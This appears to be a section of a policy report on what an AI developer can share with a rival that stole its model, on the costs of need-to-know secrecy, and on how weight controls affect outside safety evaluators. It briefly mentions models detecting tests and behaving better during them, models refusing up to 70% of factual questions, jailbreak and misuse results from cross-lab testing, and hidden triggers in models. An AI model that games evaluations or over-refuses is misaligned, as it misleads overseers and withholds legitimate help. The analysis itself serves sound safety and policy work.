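| Security practice | How to stop others from copying the weights | None directly |

Of the safety methods a developer could share, alignment training would probably help a rival the most. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. This makes the model both safer and better at doing what users want. Explaining the technique would do little for the safety of a stolen copy, which has already had this training, but it could improve the rival's next model.

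Evaluations can also raise capability, because testers who want to know the worst a model can do look for ways to improve its performance. Bucknall and colleagues point out that telling language models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, and that some reasoning models now have this instruction built in. A thief that learned of a new technique like this could apply it to the stolen copy the same day.

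A thief that wants filters around a stolen model can install them immediately. A state that took the model to plan cyberattacks would leave them out of its own system, though it might include them in a public version. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* also lists work on filtering training data, which can't help with a copy that is already trained but could make the thief's next model safer.

Interpretability tools are unusually useful to a thief because most of them need access to the model's weights, which the thief already has. They might reveal why the model behaves dangerously. They might also help the thief find hidden triggers, which Lohn said the Chinese authorities have reason to fear, or the secret passphrase a developer could use to recognize its own model. The thief could then trust the copy more and hide it better.

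A developer may want a rival that stole its model to guard the copy well, because criminals could steal the model from either of them. Suppose criminals have a 10% chance each year of stealing it from the developer and a 30% chance of stealing it from the rival. The chance that they steal it from at least one is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 37%. If the rival matched the developer's security, that chance would fall to 1 − 0.9² = 19%. If the rival's security doesn't improve, the chance will be at least 30% however well the developer protects its own systems.

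Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could work together on standards for protecting weights, including ways for outsiders to check a company's security without seeing the weights. Each company would keep its own measures confidential. An intelligence agency may like this less than a developer does, because better security makes laboratories harder to spy on.

### A ranking of areas for cooperation

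Bucknall and colleagues rate four areas of safety research by the risks of working on them with a geopolitical rival. One is verification, which means research on ways to confirm claims about AI systems, such as how much computing power went into training one. Another is protocols, which are agreed procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident. A third is infrastructure, which includes shared software and computers for safety research.

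| Area | Advances AI capabilities generally | Helps the rival catch up or pull ahead | Exposes other sensitive information | Gives the rival a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
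| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

They conclude that rivals can cooperate more easily on protocols and verification than on evaluations and infrastructure, but they don't advise against any of the four. The ratings are their own judgments. They did not try to measure the benefits of cooperating, and they did not rate alignment training or interpretability.

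Presumed theft changes the ratings for evaluations in both directions. One risk of joint testing, according to the paper, is that it may give a rival access to a model, which matters less if the rival already has it. But techniques for drawing out a model's best performance become more sensitive to share, because the rival has the model they were made for.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more cautious, suggesting that the "safer bet" may be to avoid technical matters with China and instead discuss risk management protocols or incident reporting. These topics give away the least, but they would also do the least to make a stolen copy safer, because a common definition of an incident doesn't help a thief find where the model is likely to fail.

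### Locks for other countries' warheads

The United States faced a similar choice over permissive action links, locks that stop people from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization. An unauthorized Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans, so Washington had good reason to want the Soviet Union to have them too. In the early 1960s it shared the basic idea, partly through a public speech by John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, in December 1962. Publication was therefore already a way to reach a rival.

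The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared this case with three later ones in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024).

| Recipient | Period | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Early 1960s | The United States shared the basic idea of the locks |
| China | 1990s | The United States withheld the locks |
| Russia | 1990s and 2000s | The two countries worked together on complex safety and security technology |
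| Pakistan | Around 2000 | The United States withheld the locks |

Ding argues that sharing depends on how complex the technology is and how well the two countries' scientists know and trust each other, as well as on a government's wish to help. Bucknall and colleagues, who draw on Ding's study, note that the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away sensitive information about the weapons. Later locks were more closely tied to the warhead's design. Sharing technology like that requires scientists to work together for a long time, and each side risks revealing more than it intended. American and Russian scientists built up enough trust to do it, but the Americans had no such relationships with their counterparts in China or Pakistan.

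The United States did have some nuclear contact with China. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that the two countries began to cooperate on nuclear science, power and civil safety soon after their political opening in the early 1970s. Their weapons laboratories started exchanges in the 1990s, but these ended after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American warhead designs. The suspicion of theft therefore ended contacts that might one day have let the two sides share more complex safety technology.

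Relations between the United States and China have not fully recovered. The two countries opened a nuclear security center near Beijing ten years ago, but strategic competition has since derailed their official work on the subject, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that hosted a meeting of experts there in July to continue the discussion (NTI, 2026). RAND advises starting such contacts on AI early, because the history of nuclear weapon locks suggests that later cooperation may depend on them.

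Many AI safety tests are easier to hand over than a modern warhead lock. For example, Anthropic has released Petri, an open-source tool that uses AI agents to create test situations for other models, and a rival that stole a model can download it too. Alignment training is more like those locks, since much of the skill may lie in experience that the developer's staff have never written down. Sharing it is also riskier than sharing a lock, because better training can make a model more capable, whereas a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful.

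### Two competitors that tested each other's models

In the best-known exchange between competing developers, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's public models in the summer of 2025 and published their results that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public interface, so Anthropic didn't have to share any weights (OpenAI, 2025). Both companies relaxed some of their models' safeguards to allow the tests.

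Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that none of the models seemed seriously misaligned in Anthropic's tests, which covered misuse, flattery, sabotage and self-preservation. OpenAI's o3 behaved best, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse and gave detailed instructions for making drugs. The Claude models followed their developer's instructions well when users tried to override them, but were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. On tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions.

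OpenAI wrote that it was already working on most of the problems Anthropic raised, but that it still found it useful to see its models in unfamiliar situations. The tests were fairly easy to run, and OpenAI thought shared software would make them easier still.

In one test from the exercise, OpenAI reused conversations in which people had found weaknesses in particular OpenAI models. The Claude models did well, but they may have had other weaknesses that these conversations didn't reveal. This limitation would matter much less with a stolen model, because the copy has the same weaknesses as the original until the thief retrains it. The developer can therefore find the copy's faults by testing its own model, without access to the thief's computers. For the same reason, publishing a jailbreak that works on the copy would endanger the developer's own customers. The developer would need to fix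 its own version first, and could then describe the fault without printing the exact prompts.

Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* notes that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its tools in the same month, after OpenAI's programmers allegedly broke its terms by using Claude while building new GPT models. So companies can exchange safety results even while one accuses the other of misusing its technology. But these two companies share a legal system, and Anthropic could withdraw OpenAI's access. Neither protection would apply against a foreign government that had Anthropic's weights.

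### What have Washington and Beijing exchanged?

American and Chinese academics have worked together on AI safety for years. Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, though most of these papers have no foreign co-author. Their governments have done much less. American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November the two presidents agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

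The next official AI dialogue, the first under President Trump, did not take place until September 2026 (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents, and kept chip export controls out of the talks (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Later that week, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for such warnings and to continue the dialogue.

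In November, Bessent said that the two governments also expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). This goes further than RAND recommended, since Bucknall and colleagues rank evaluations among the riskier areas. The risk depends on which tests the governments share. Tests for false or biased answers reveal little, but those that check whether a model can help make a chemical weapon may contain knowledge that neither government wants to spread.

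The victim of a theft can use the warning channel more easily than the thief can. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports Bessent's hope that each side would promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. If an American model turned out to have a dangerous fault, Washington could tell Beijing without mentioning theft, and the warning would reach anyone in the Chinese government who was running a copy. But if a stolen copy caused an accident in China, Beijing could not describe the accident fully without admitting where the model came from, so it might stay silent when other countries most needed to know. The two governments could reduce this problem by agreeing that a warning need only describe the danger, not the model. By mid-November they had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what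 would happen after a warning.

### Would safety help make theft pay?

Safety methods may make a stolen model more useful, because a thief that trusts its copy will probably use it more. The extra use could cancel out the gain in safety. Suppose a method cuts the chance of an accident per task by a fraction *s*, and the thief responds by increasing the number of tasks by a fraction *g*. The total risk of an accident still falls if

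(1 − *s*)(1 + *g*) < 1, so *g* < *s* / (1 − *s*).

If the method halves the risk of each task, the thief would have to more than double its use of the model before the total risk rose. If it cuts the risk of each task by only 20%, an increase in use of more than 25% would raise the total. So the best methods to share are those that prevent many accidents without making the model much more attractive to use. A test for a dangerous fault may meet this standard, but a new kind of alignment training may not.

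This calculation covers only accidents. A rival that uses its copy more also grows stronger, and safety methods don't stop it from causing harm on purpose. One counterargument is that a state that stole a frontier model will probably use it with or without help. This is convincing for a state in a close race but less so for one that distrusts foreign models, because the developer's own tests might persuade it to use the copy.

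Export rules are a more practical obstacle. Researchers who work with foreign colleagues may have to check those colleagues against sanctions lists and consult the Commerce Control List, the American government's catalog of restricted goods and technologies. The list includes some encryption software, which could affect advice on protecting weights. American rules have long exempted most information that is freely available to anyone, so a company usually takes less legal risk by publishing a method than by explaining it privately to a foreign laboratory. If a method is too sensitive to publish, the company should let its government decide whether to share it, since the government can authorize an exchange or conduct one itself.

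Helping a thief may also encourage it to steal again. If the victim supplies tests and repairs after every theft, the next theft becomes more valuable and seems less likely to bring punishment. The strength of this objection depends on what the victim shares. General methods, such as Petri, are just as useful to a company that trained its own model, so publishing them gives nobody an extra reason to steal. A detailed list of one model's faults is useful mainly to people who have that model, so a thief that expects such a list for each new model has more to gain from stealing again.

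The victim of a theft can share safety methods without forgiving the theft. The American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation in the same month that Trump and Xi agreed on the warning channel. The United States may also benefit. Former American officials quoted by Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, argued that safety talks give it valuable insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities. But China can learn about the United States in the same way, and it is too early to tell whether the talks have emboldened Chinese companies or spies.

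A developer can limit the encouragement by publishing general methods freely and keeping most model-specific faults to itself. It should still warn the thief about any fault that could cause a disaster outside the thief's country, because withholding the warning might harm everyone else far more than it would punish the thief.

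## What do need-to-know rules cost a research organization?

A developer that publishes its safety methods may still want to hide the rest of its research, even from most of its own staff. Under need-to-know rules, also called compartmentalization, each worker learns only what their own task requires, so a worker who spies or leaves for a competitor can reveal only part of what the developer knows. Scientists who have worked under such rules often complain that the rules slow research. General Leslie Groves, who imposed the most famous set on the Manhattan Project, thought they made people work better. Few measurements exist to settle the disagreement.

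### How secrecy slows research

Discoveries often come from combining what two people know, and need-to-know rules prevent many of those exchanges. In a laboratory of 100 researchers, 4,950 pairs could compare notes. If managers divide the researchers into five closed teams of 20, only 950 pairs (19%) still can. Most of the other 4,000 pairs would have had nothing useful to tell each other, but nobody can identify the exceptions in advance.

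Closed teams also repeat each other's work, especially the failures. A team that finds a good method will eventually share it, but other teams may never hear about an experiment that failed. In AI, repeating a failed training run can waste a lot of expensive computing power.

Mistakes also last longer, because a team that may not ask how colleagues got the results it uses can't easily notice a fault in the data or the code. A task force of the Defense Science Board (1970), a panel that advises the Pentagon on science, warned that secrecy could do more harm than good by "stifling critical discussion and review".

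Secrecy can also put off the best scientists, and the task force noted that laboratories doing highly secret work were finding it harder and harder to recruit them. Isolation from other scientists also made the work worse. One member predicted that if this continued for another decade, American weapons research would be little better than mediocre.

### Did secrecy delay the atomic bomb?

The Manhattan Project is the best-known case, and the people who ran it and worked on it disagreed about the harm its secrecy had done. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* describes its two basic rules. Employees could receive information only if they needed it for their work, and they could receive only as much as the work required. The project put them in small teams where possible and forbade each team to inspect or discuss the others' work.

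The Army applied the same idea to construction and purchasing. It split up blueprints so no one person could learn much about the whole project, had companies make equipment in one place and assemble it in another, and divided orders for raw materials among several suppliers. Workers at one uranium plant received a plausible but false account of what they were making.

General Groves called compartmentalization "the very heart of security". He also thought it improved the project's efficiency by making people "stick to their knitting" instead of satisfying their curiosity. This is more plausible for plant workers than for physicists looking for new ideas, but the project needed far more plant workers than physicists. In *Groves and the Scientists*, the historian Stanley Goldberg (1995) credits Groves with understanding that the scientists' work was crucial but was only one of many critical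 parts of the project.

The physicist Leo Szilard made the strongest accusation against the rules, telling a Senate committee in December 1945 that they had delayed the bomb by 18 months. His main example was the discovery that the project could produce enough light uranium, the rare form that explodes, to make bombs. He said American scientists had all the facts they needed but failed to combine them because "the two two's were in a different compartment".

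According to Leviero's report of the hearing, *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*, Szilard thought the Americans should have understood this by the fall of 1940. British scientists, who were free to talk to each other, worked it out and told Washington in mid-1941. Szilard said that if the Americans had understood it in 1940, they would most likely have had bombs before the Allies invaded Europe in June 1944.

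These dates don't fully support the claim. From the fall of 1940 to the middle of 1941 is about nine months, half the delay Szilard alleged. Those months also came before Groves and the Army took over in 1942. A civilian research committee had imposed strict compartmentalization in June 1940, so if Szilard was right, civilians were the first to blame. His estimate that the bomb could have been ready by about the spring of 1944 was also only his "best guess".

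Szilard also said that security rules had kept American scientists from discussing plutonium production with their Canadian colleagues, who then developed a better process. The Americans lost by not hearing about it sooner. But the Canadians might never have looked for another process if the Americans had shown them theirs, so keeping teams apart sometimes helps too.

Both men had a stake in their testimony. Groves was defending his own rules after the war, and Szilard was addressing senators who were deciding how secret future atomic research should be. Complaints made during the project are better evidence. In December 1942 Arthur Compton, who directed the project's laboratory in Chicago, suggested letting more "responsible persons" work free of compartmentalization. In June 1943 Richard Tolman, Groves's own scientific adviser, worried that the rules for exchanges between Chicago and Los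 Alamos might be too strict. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month, saying that working under the policy was like doing a very hard job "with three hands tied behind your back".

These complaints show that the rules hindered the work, but not how many months they added to it. In September 1945, James Franck, whose group had predicted the arms race, gave perhaps the fairest judgment. He conceded that the Army had to be strict, but said the country had paid a "stiff price" in wasted talent and lost time.

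The rules did not keep the Manhattan Project's secrets from the Soviet Union either. The National Counterintelligence Center describes Soviet spies at Berkeley, Chicago and Los Alamos, and says the information from Los Alamos was the most useful. Compartments may still have limited what each spy could take, but there is no way to test this.

### An open laboratory inside a fence

Los Alamos was a partial exception to the rules. Its director, Oppenheimer, held a weekly colloquium where scientists discussed technical problems from across the laboratory. According to a history from OSTI, the US Department of Energy's scientific information office, Groves complained about the colloquium and Oppenheimer replied that it was good for morale. They agreed to admit scientists but not technicians.

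The laboratory also let its own managers decide who could read what. Group leaders could give someone access to particular information, and division leaders could give any cleared person general access by writing a recommendation. The Nuclear Museum stresses that this openness stayed "inside the fence". Elsewhere in the project, staff needed Groves's permission even to travel between sites.

Los Alamos still had difficulty exchanging information with other sites. Groves forbade discussion of production schedules and engineering details at Chicago and Oak Ridge, though Los Alamos badly needed this information. The June 1943 agreement named the people at Chicago and Los Alamos who could exchange information and listed the subjects they could discuss. For the most sensitive subjects, Oppenheimer or a chosen group leader had to visit Chicago.

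The success of Los Alamos is weak evidence that openness made research faster, because its scientists also had exceptional talent and almost unlimited money. But they designed and built the bombs in less than three years, which shows that a laboratory can be fairly open internally and still finish a very difficult secret project quickly.

### What have researchers measured?

The best measurements come from another wartime policy. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret, about one in 25 filed. Inventors who disobeyed risked losing their patents and going to prison. The office lifted nearly all the orders at once in November 1945. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) used the policy to measure how secrecy affected later inventions.

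Because most of the secrecy orders ended at the same time, an invention from 1940 stayed secret for years and one from mid-1945 for only a few months. Gross compared secret patents with others filed in the same field and year, then checked whether the difference depended on how long the secrecy lasted. This is fairer than only comparing secret patents with open ones, because officials tended to keep the more important inventions secret.

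Secret patents filed in 1945 by companies outside the government's wartime research program were nearly 15% more likely than those filed in 1940 to be cited as related work by a later patent, after adjusting for the usual differences between years. The gap was largest for citations from patents filed three or four years later, then faded. Gross concludes that secrecy prevented a generation of follow-on inventions but didn't cause people to forget the originals for good.

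Patents that officials considered keeping secret but left open showed no such pattern, which suggests that secrecy was responsible. Small firms with many secret patents were also more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and this lasted until at least 1960. Gross can't tell whether they invented less or just stopped filing patents.

The policy did keep the inventions secret. New technical words from the titles of secret patents became much more common in books and other patents only in 1945. But the secrecy also prevented other inventions.

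Gross found that secrecy had no detectable effect on citations for companies that did wartime research under government contract. These contractors could ask permission to tell others, particularly military suppliers, about a secret invention. This may be why secrecy hurt them less, though the study doesn't prove it.

Gross also cites several more recent studies with similar results. They found that better access to patent documents, or earlier publication, led to more patenting, citations and licensing. Some legal scholars are skeptical, because lawyers write patents to reveal as little as possible and inventors have reasons not to read them.

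None of this work measures need-to-know rules inside a single organization. Managers who oversee several teams can spot some duplicated work, which nobody could do across rival companies. But teams in one laboratory depend on each other's results much more than separate companies do, so restricting what they share could do more harm. An AI developer also has less time to recover from losing three or four years of follow-on work, because its closest rivals are only months behind.

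The Defense Science Board task force considered secrecy in military research more directly, though it relied on its members' judgment. The physicist Frederick Seitz chaired it, and Edward Teller was a member. The task force guessed that tightly controlled information stayed secret for about five years on average, but advised the Pentagon not to count on more than one year for anything vital. It thought the government could usefully cut the amount of secret technical information by as much as 90%.

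As evidence, the task force pointed out that America's lead in computers and microwave electronics grew after the government released its wartime research in 1946, and that reactor research sped up after a similar release in the 1950s. Both fields might have grown quickly anyway. The task force also thought that restricting a difficult program to a short list of approved people would more likely than not seriously impede it. It examined one such program, Eighth Card, and concluded that the government should never have restricted it this way.

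The members acknowledged that such restrictions had been more workable during the war, when most of the best scientists were already doing secret research full time. Leading AI companies are in a similar position today because they employ many of the best researchers in their field. They can probably keep their work from the public with less harm to their research than the Pentagon could in 1970, as long as they let their own researchers talk to each other.

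### Information barriers inside AI companies

The controls on copying at RAND's SL3 and SL4 protect a model's weights. Under these controls, a researcher who wants to inspect the weights or take out a large set of results may have to wait, ask permission or redesign the experiment, but researchers can still discuss ideas with each other. To protect training methods, a developer has to restrict what its staff tell each other.

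OpenAI has applied need-to-know rules under a system it calls tenting. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), only people the company has admitted to a project can see its code and data or take part in conversations about it. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* reports that during the development of the o1 reasoning model, code-named Strawberry, in 2024, staff could discuss the model in shared offices only if the company had cleared them for it.

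Some OpenAI staff found the need-to-know restrictions almost impossible to work with. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. OpenAI has since refined the system but still keeps information in separate compartments. These accounts come from a few people who spoke to reporters, so they show that the rules annoyed staff but not that the rules delayed o1.

OpenAI's tenting makes more sense as a defense against spies, careless talk and employees who leave for competitors than as a response to distillation. Both outlets connect the company's tighter security to its suspicion that DeepSeek had distilled its models, but tenting can't prevent distillation and began before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

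### When do the rules pay for themselves?

Aschenbrenner was willing to have American laboratories work at 90% of their speed in exchange for keeping their secrets. At that speed, a developer loses about five weeks of progress a year, which is nearly as long as the delay in training that Amodei called "very substantial".

The true figure could be higher. The first atomic test came about 57 months after the fall of 1940. If compartmentalization added 18 months, it accounted for almost a third of that time, or about 16% if it added only the nine months that Szilard's dates support.

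Szilard's example also suggests why a developer might underestimate how much the rules slow its research. The rules might create a 10% chance each year of missing an idea worth 12 months of progress. The average loss would be 1.2 months a year, the same as if the rules slowed every project by 10%. But in most years they would seem to cause no delay, and in a bad year nobody would know what the laboratory had missed.

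If a rival has already stolen the current model, the rules can't take it back. They can repay their cost only by keeping later models and methods from the rival. A developer that cares mainly about its lead over that rival gains from the rules if

cut in the yearly chance of a theft × months the theft would give the rival > months the rules cost.

The earlier examples of stolen models give some idea of the second number: 4.8 months for a slow thief, and one to four months for a rival already close behind.

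| What the next theft would give the rival | Cut needed if the rules slow research by 10% | Cut needed if they slow it by 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8 months | 25 percentage points | 7.5 points |
| 4 months | 30 points | 9 points |
| 1 month | No cut is enough | 36 points |

Need-to-know rules may not cut the chance of model weights being stolen by as much as 25 or 30 percentage points. They mostly stop insiders, and a hacker who breaks into the servers can copy the weights whether or not staff are allowed to discuss them. Suppose the rules lower the yearly chance of theft from 60% to 45%, and a theft would give the rival 4.8 months. The rules would then reduce the rival's expected gain by 0.72 months a year. That would justify slowing the developer's research by 3%, which loses 0.36 months a year, but not by 10%, which loses 1.2 months.

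The rules are more promising for protecting methods, because a rival can keep using a stolen method in later models. If a method raised the rival's pace by a tenth of the developer's pace, the rival would gain 1.2 months every year, as much as the developer would lose from a 10% slowdown. Methods are also the easiest thing for insiders to take. But other researchers may discover a method independently within months, and the rules would then no longer protect it.

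A company also has to include its domestic competitors in the calculation. A 10% slowdown sets it back 1.2 months relative to all of them, including those that would never steal from it, unless the government makes them follow the same rules.

### Can better rules cost less?

Much of the harm probably comes from restricting the wrong things. The Defense Science Board task force wanted to concentrate secrecy on detailed designs and special manufacturing techniques, and to leave research and early development open. It argued that officials could enforce the rules much more strictly if they had a tenth as many secrets to guard. An AI developer could restrict the weights and the exact recipe for its next large training run, while letting its researchers discuss early experiments freely. The task force wanted the Pentagon to publish such early work, but an AI developer wouldn't have to.

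Compton's idea of letting a few people move between compartments also seems like a good tradeoff. If one leader from each of the laboratory's five closed teams of 20 knew everything, there would be someone who could connect any promising pair of ideas. A spy placed at random would learn 24% of the laboratory's secrets on average, compared with 20% if nobody could cross between teams and 100% if there were no teams. A real spy agency would try to recruit the leaders, so the risk is higher than that, but a company can watch five people much more closely than 100.

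A developer might have an AI model read every team's work and point out duplication, errors and useful connections. But anyone who could question the model freely, or steal its records, might get everything at once. So the model would have to tell each team only that another team had something relevant, and leave a manager to decide what the teams could share.

Permission to share information has to be quick, and it shouldn't be all or nothing. Group leaders at Los Alamos could show a colleague one document without opening the whole project. Staff who had to apply to Groves for each exchange would have had more reason to do without the information. Secrets should also expire. The task force wanted every secret document to have an end date, usually one to five years away, that could be extended only if someone justified it. In AI, many restrictions on discussing a method could end after a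 few months, once rivals had matched it.

The main argument against letting researchers talk freely within a secure site is that spies can get inside too. Stricter compartments at Los Alamos might have kept some secrets from Klaus Fuchs, though not those he needed for his own work. They would have helped less against David Greenglass, an Army sergeant who also passed on secrets from Los Alamos, because the colloquium admitted only scientists and so already excluded him. A developer that lets its researchers talk freely therefore has to rely more on vetting hires and on noticing when someone collects information their work doesn't require.

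## Do tighter controls on weights slow alignment research?

Tighter controls on weights probably slow alignment research. Unlike need-to-know rules, which limit conversations, these controls limit experiments, and alignment research often requires looking inside a model or retraining it. A developer with good tools could avoid much of the delay. Researchers outside the company face much greater limits, most of which do little to protect the weights.

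### Which research needs the weights?

A researcher with black-box access can only send a model prompts and read its answers. White-box access adds the model's internals, including its weights, its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt) and its gradients, which show how a small change in each weight would alter the result. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) also defines a grey-box level between the two.

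*Structured Access for Third Party Research* matches areas of research to what researchers need to do with a model: sample its answers, fine-tune it, inspect it or modify it. Some also need background information, such as what data the developer trained it on. The needs are roughly as follows.

| Research | What the researcher must be able to do | Are ordinary queries enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of dangerous abilities or refusals | Send prompts and read answers | Usually |
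| Studies of a model's reasoning | Read its raw chain of thought, the steps it writes before answering | Only if the developer shows them |
| Fine-tuning experiments | Train the model on new examples, then test it | No |
| Interpretability | Record activations, and change them to see what happens | No |
| Audits of training | Compare checkpoints, training data and records | No |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor should at least be able to query the model (black-box access), because queries provide evidence about the actual system, work for any kind of model and carry less risk than deeper access. It also claims that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That claim is less convincing now that some models can detect tests and may behave better during them than in ordinary use.

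Even research that needs the weights doesn't require researchers to have their own copy. To study activations, for example, a researcher needs a computer that runs the model and returns them. How much the controls slow alignment research therefore depends largely on whether the developer builds tools that do this well.

### What changes for the developer's own staff?

*The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control*, a LessWrong post, describes a service that lets customers fine-tune models without direct access to the weights. The post includes an outsider's guess that 90% of the researchers who fine-tune models at frontier developers do it with scripts on machines that can read the weights. If that is anywhere near right, stricter controls would change the daily work of many researchers.

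Tinker uses LoRA, which trains a small set of extra numbers and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. Thinking Machines, which makes Tinker, argues that LoRA works as well as full fine-tuning for many common purposes. Alignment researchers who want to study what happens when training changes all of a model's original weights would still need another tool.

Interpretability runs into a different problem, SL4's limit on how fast data can leave storage, because activations take up far more space than text. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each producing 16,384 numbers for every token, and each number takes two bytes. The activations for one token then take up

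100 × 16,384 × 2 ≈ 3.3 million bytes.

A million tokens would produce 3.3 terabytes of activations. If the limit on outgoing data were strict enough that stealing two terabytes of weights took a year, the activations would take about 20 months to get out, while the text itself would take about a minute. Such a limit would hardly affect people who only query the model, but it could stop an interpretability project unless the researchers can do their analysis inside the secure system and take out only the results.

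Approvals also slow research, especially when researchers need them often. A researcher who runs one experiment every two days completes 30 in 60 working days. Waiting a day for permission before each one cuts that to 20, while a single approval for the whole project would add one day. If 40% of a company's alignment work needed the weights and that work slowed by a third, total output would fall by about 13%.

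These numbers are illustrative. Measurements of the actual delay are hard to find, and developers disclose more about the purpose of their controls than about what their researchers lose because of them. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the company's safety policy, Anthropic now requires protection against insiders and recommends that the whole industry guard against all insiders, including the chief executive. A rule that broad is unlikely to exempt alignment researchers.

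Slower alignment research matters most if other research doesn't slow down with it. Suppose a dangerous capability is 12 months away at the current pace. If controls slow all research by 10%, it will arrive after 13.3 months, and alignment researchers will still have done 12 months' worth of work by then. If the controls slow only alignment research, the capability will arrive after 12 months, and alignment researchers will have done 10.8 months' worth. A company could easily cause this by giving standing access to the teams that train its products and making alignment researchers apply for each experiment. It would do better to apply the same rules to both groups, though slowing all research would reduce its lead over its rivals.

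### What can outsiders examine?

Before 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested models by querying them. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that this was not enough. An auditor with white-box access can use gradients to search for inputs that make a model misbehave, look inside the model for the cause of a behavior, and fine-tune it to find out whether it still has abilities that it normally refuses to use. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see how the company trained and deployed the model, including the code, data and internal test results. They thought technical, physical and legal safeguards could keep the security risk small.

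Two years later, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reported that most outside evaluations still typically relied on black-box access. In September, Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, also criticized the timing of tests. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) pointed out that evaluators often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. But a model can do harm while the company is still using it internally, and safety also depends on procedures that testing a model can't reveal. Apollo argued that final tests could not have caught the problem behind the incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

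Developers then began to let some evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit, would have "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on the company's equipment. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations that would work at OpenAI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms.

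| Evaluator and developer | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, on company equipment | Anthropic can redact sensitive findings |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints and training data, for four months | Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
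| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, raw chains of thought and internal tests, for six weeks | Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

OpenAI's program gives outside researchers less than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access, though Transluce can publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

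By early December, Apollo was complaining publicly. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterization. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had described a wider plan to examine training, evaluations and internal use. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits on Apollo's access could prevent it from reaching a definitive finding.

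This dispute has little to do with the security of weights. These evaluators work inside the company, and none of the published terms let them take a model away. Limits on which training run they can study or what they can publish mainly protect the company's methods and possibly its reputation, although Apollo's terms bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable.

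Academics without such an arrangement have to use public interfaces or open-weight models, so they can't study a developer's best model until it comes out. *Model access for third parties* argues that this used to matter little, because researchers waited only a few weeks and the next model was only slightly better. It predicts longer waits as governments become more involved in releases and models need more vetting. It also suggests that developers may never widely release AI that does research better than people. Academics then couldn't study the models a thief would most want to steal.

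### What did Anthropic keep out of METR's report?

An evaluator can learn things the public can't, as METR did in its November assessment of how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic showed METR internal data on each stage of training, scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. Bot Mutiny reports that METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

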